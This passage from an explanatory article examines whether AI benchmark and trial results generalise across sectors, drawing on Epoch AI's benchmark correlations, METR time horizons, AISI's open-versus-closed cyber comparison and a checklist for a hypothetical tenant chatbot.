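Their last category, distributional concealment, covers averages that hide poor results for some groups. One example is SafeRent, a score landlords used to screen tenants. Critics alleged that the score ignored housing vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent on average, and was disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants. The company behind it denied wrongdoing but agreed not to issue automatic recommendations on many voucher holders for five years.

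The failures can also occur together. The healthcare programme is an example of both proxy displacement and distributional concealment, because its poorly chosen measure harmed one group in particular.

Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic, not anecdotal. The cases partly support this and give a school or law firm good reason to look for problems that hospitals have already found. But the researchers selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so the failure rate remains unknown. They could have collected the same 28 failures from 30 systems, a failure rate above 90%, or from 3,000, a rate below 1%.

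The paper doesn't explain how the cases were found, and it gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Some of the cases are also weaker than the term "failure" implies. The claim that AI-written study notes plausibly harm learning is an inference from research on memory. The entry on tutoring software mainly describes a gap in the evidence rather than a bad result, because researchers seldom measure whether learning carries over to new problems.

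Several other cases, including the healthcare programme, SafeRent and the Epic sepsis model, involve predictive software, although the paper's argument is about generative AI. Proxy displacement could easily affect both kinds of system, since people choose the measures for both. But a chatbot won't necessarily fail as often as a sepsis model, or for the same reasons.

To estimate how often systems fail, researchers would have to choose which systems to study before knowing how they turned out. If they picked 60 at random from all those that organisations introduced in a given year, and 15 proved no better than what they replaced, the failure rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 36%. Mondal and Bhardwaj's proposal would make this possible by having organisations register what they will measure before introducing a system, then contribute the results to a shared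 database. If successes were recorded as reliably as failures, the database would provide the total needed to calculate a failure rate.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

Another argument for generalising is about the models instead of their users. If a single underlying ability determined how well a model does at everything, its results in one sector would be strong evidence of how well it would do in others.

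Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Some of this agreement exists simply because newer models are better at almost everything. Imagine three old models and three new ones with these scores:

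| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10 | 30 |
| Old B | 20 | 10 |
| Old C | 30 | 20 |
| New D | 70 | 90 |
| New E | 80 | 70 |
| New F | 90 | 80 |

The rank correlation between mathematics and coding scores is 0.66 across all six models, but −0.5 among the three old models and among the three new ones. A buyer choosing between D, E and F would therefore learn nothing useful about coding from the mathematics scores. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and notes that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span many years.

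The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces 39 benchmarks to one score per model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to measure how much such a score leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look slightly more alike than they are.

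The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, which is why the title uses the word "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

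The difference matters for a sector that nobody has tested. In the deep world, progress in coding is a reason to expect progress in diagnosing illness from a Kenyan clinic's notes, whereas in the contingent world, diagnosis improves only if a developer works on it, and developers may have little commercial reason to do so. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though not conclusive. It would be better to test whether scores on a very unusual task follow the general pattern, but outsiders don't know which tasks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

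The general pattern may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies methods from human intelligence testing to 39 models from 2019 to 2025. All 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive, from 0.42 to 0.96. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. This drop would fit with models becoming more specialised, but it could also be chance, as Krakauer acknowledges, because the later group contains only four models with complete scores.

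Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low overall index score despite being very capable in their own field. A hospital would therefore be making a mistake if it chose an X-ray model by its general index score.

These findings suggest that a much newer model will probably do better on most benchmarks, including ones outside the sector where someone first tested it. They don't support a prediction about performance in use, because every score in the index comes from a benchmark. Performance in use also depends on how well patients and tenants describe their problems, and they don't get better at this when a new model comes out, even though it may know more medicine and law.

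### The same trend at very different levels

AI abilities in different domains can improve at similar rates but remain at very different levels. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics competitions and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

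This is consistent with the high correlations, which concern only the order of the models, not how much they can do. If two abilities both double every four months and one started 50 times lower, the same models will lead on both. The weaker ability will be about 23 months behind, because making up a factor of 50 takes between five and six doublings.

Growth rates also differed. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly than AI did on software tasks, doubling about every 20 months, though METR had to use a different method to measure it. Anyone who assumed that AI as a whole was improving as fast as it was on software tasks would have badly overestimated progress in self-driving.

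Poor performance may have specific causes. OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better clicking might therefore close much of the gap without any improvement in reasoning. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read the text of a web page's code, so clicking may not fully explain the poor performance.

The horizons outside software are rough estimates. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It also had few benchmarks from areas where AI is weak. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks. The horizon lengths are also out of date, since METR's main time horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper (METR,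 2026).

For some kinds of work, a time horizon isn't a sensible measure. METR found that OpenAI's o1 was no more likely to fail on expensive freelance programming jobs than on cheap ones, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. Models also answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. Like an effect size, a measure that works well in one field may therefore be useless in another.

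METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take people with little background knowledge of them, such as a new employee or an outside contractor. Someone who has worked at the company for years may do in one hour what takes a newcomer eight.

### Two results that people could stretch too far

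Some researchers state the limits of their own results. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

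AISI found that open models are four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, but it states that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". The caution is justified because the gap varied even within hacking. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and hadn't been among the best.

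AISI's statement is slightly too strict if taken literally. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so an open model that catches up in hacking has probably improved at some other things, such as programming. But this doesn't predict how much it has improved, so anyone who wants to know the gap in medicine has to measure it there rather than assume the four to seven months found in hacking.

People have overgeneralized from METR's first trial of programmers, citing its 19% slowdown as a verdict on AI as a whole. The trial does refute the claim that AI always speeds up skilled people. The slowdown probably happened because the programmers knew things about their projects that the AI didn't, and the same gap could affect a lawyer who has handled one client's affairs for ten years.

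The 19% itself applies only to experts working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools. Suppose such work makes up a fifth of a company's programming time, and AI cuts the time for the rest by 20%. The overall change would then be

0.2 × 19% + 0.8 × (−20%) ≈ −12%,

so the company would save time even if the trial's result were exactly right for its experts. People who cite the unreliable −18% from METR's second experiment as the effect of AI on programming make the same error in the opposite direction.

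### Checks before applying a result elsewhere

Before applying a result elsewhere, it helps to compare the model, the task, the users, how soon people find out that an answer was wrong, how much harm an error could do, and the outcome that researchers measured. A programmer can test code within seconds, while a patient with a wrong diagnosis may not find out for weeks. The harm an error could do determines how reliable a system has to be. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time could be useful for drafting emails but unacceptable for choosing drug doses.

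A housing charity that wants to offer tenants a chatbot could compare its plans with the Oxford trial:

| Check | Oxford trial | Invented chatbot for tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | A 2026 model that asks more questions |
| Task | Name a condition and decide where to seek help | Decide how to respond to an eviction notice |
| Users | UK adults given a written case | Tenants with a real notice |
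| Feedback | None during the conversation | A court decision weeks later |
| Cost of an error | None for participants, possibly death for a real patient | Possibly the loss of a home |
| Outcome | Share who chose the right level of care | Share who reply correctly before the deadline |

The charity should not use the Oxford percentages, because all six rows differ. If only the mix of users differed, it might be able to reweight them. Tenants could still leave out important facts, as the Oxford users did, because they may not know which ones matter, although a model that asks more questions should reduce the problem. The charity can check this by counting, in a few hundred real conversations, how often the tenant leaves out the date of the notice and how often the chatbot then asks for it. To find out whether the chatbot helps more tenants reply in time, the charity would have to give it to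 only some tenants and compare them with the rest.
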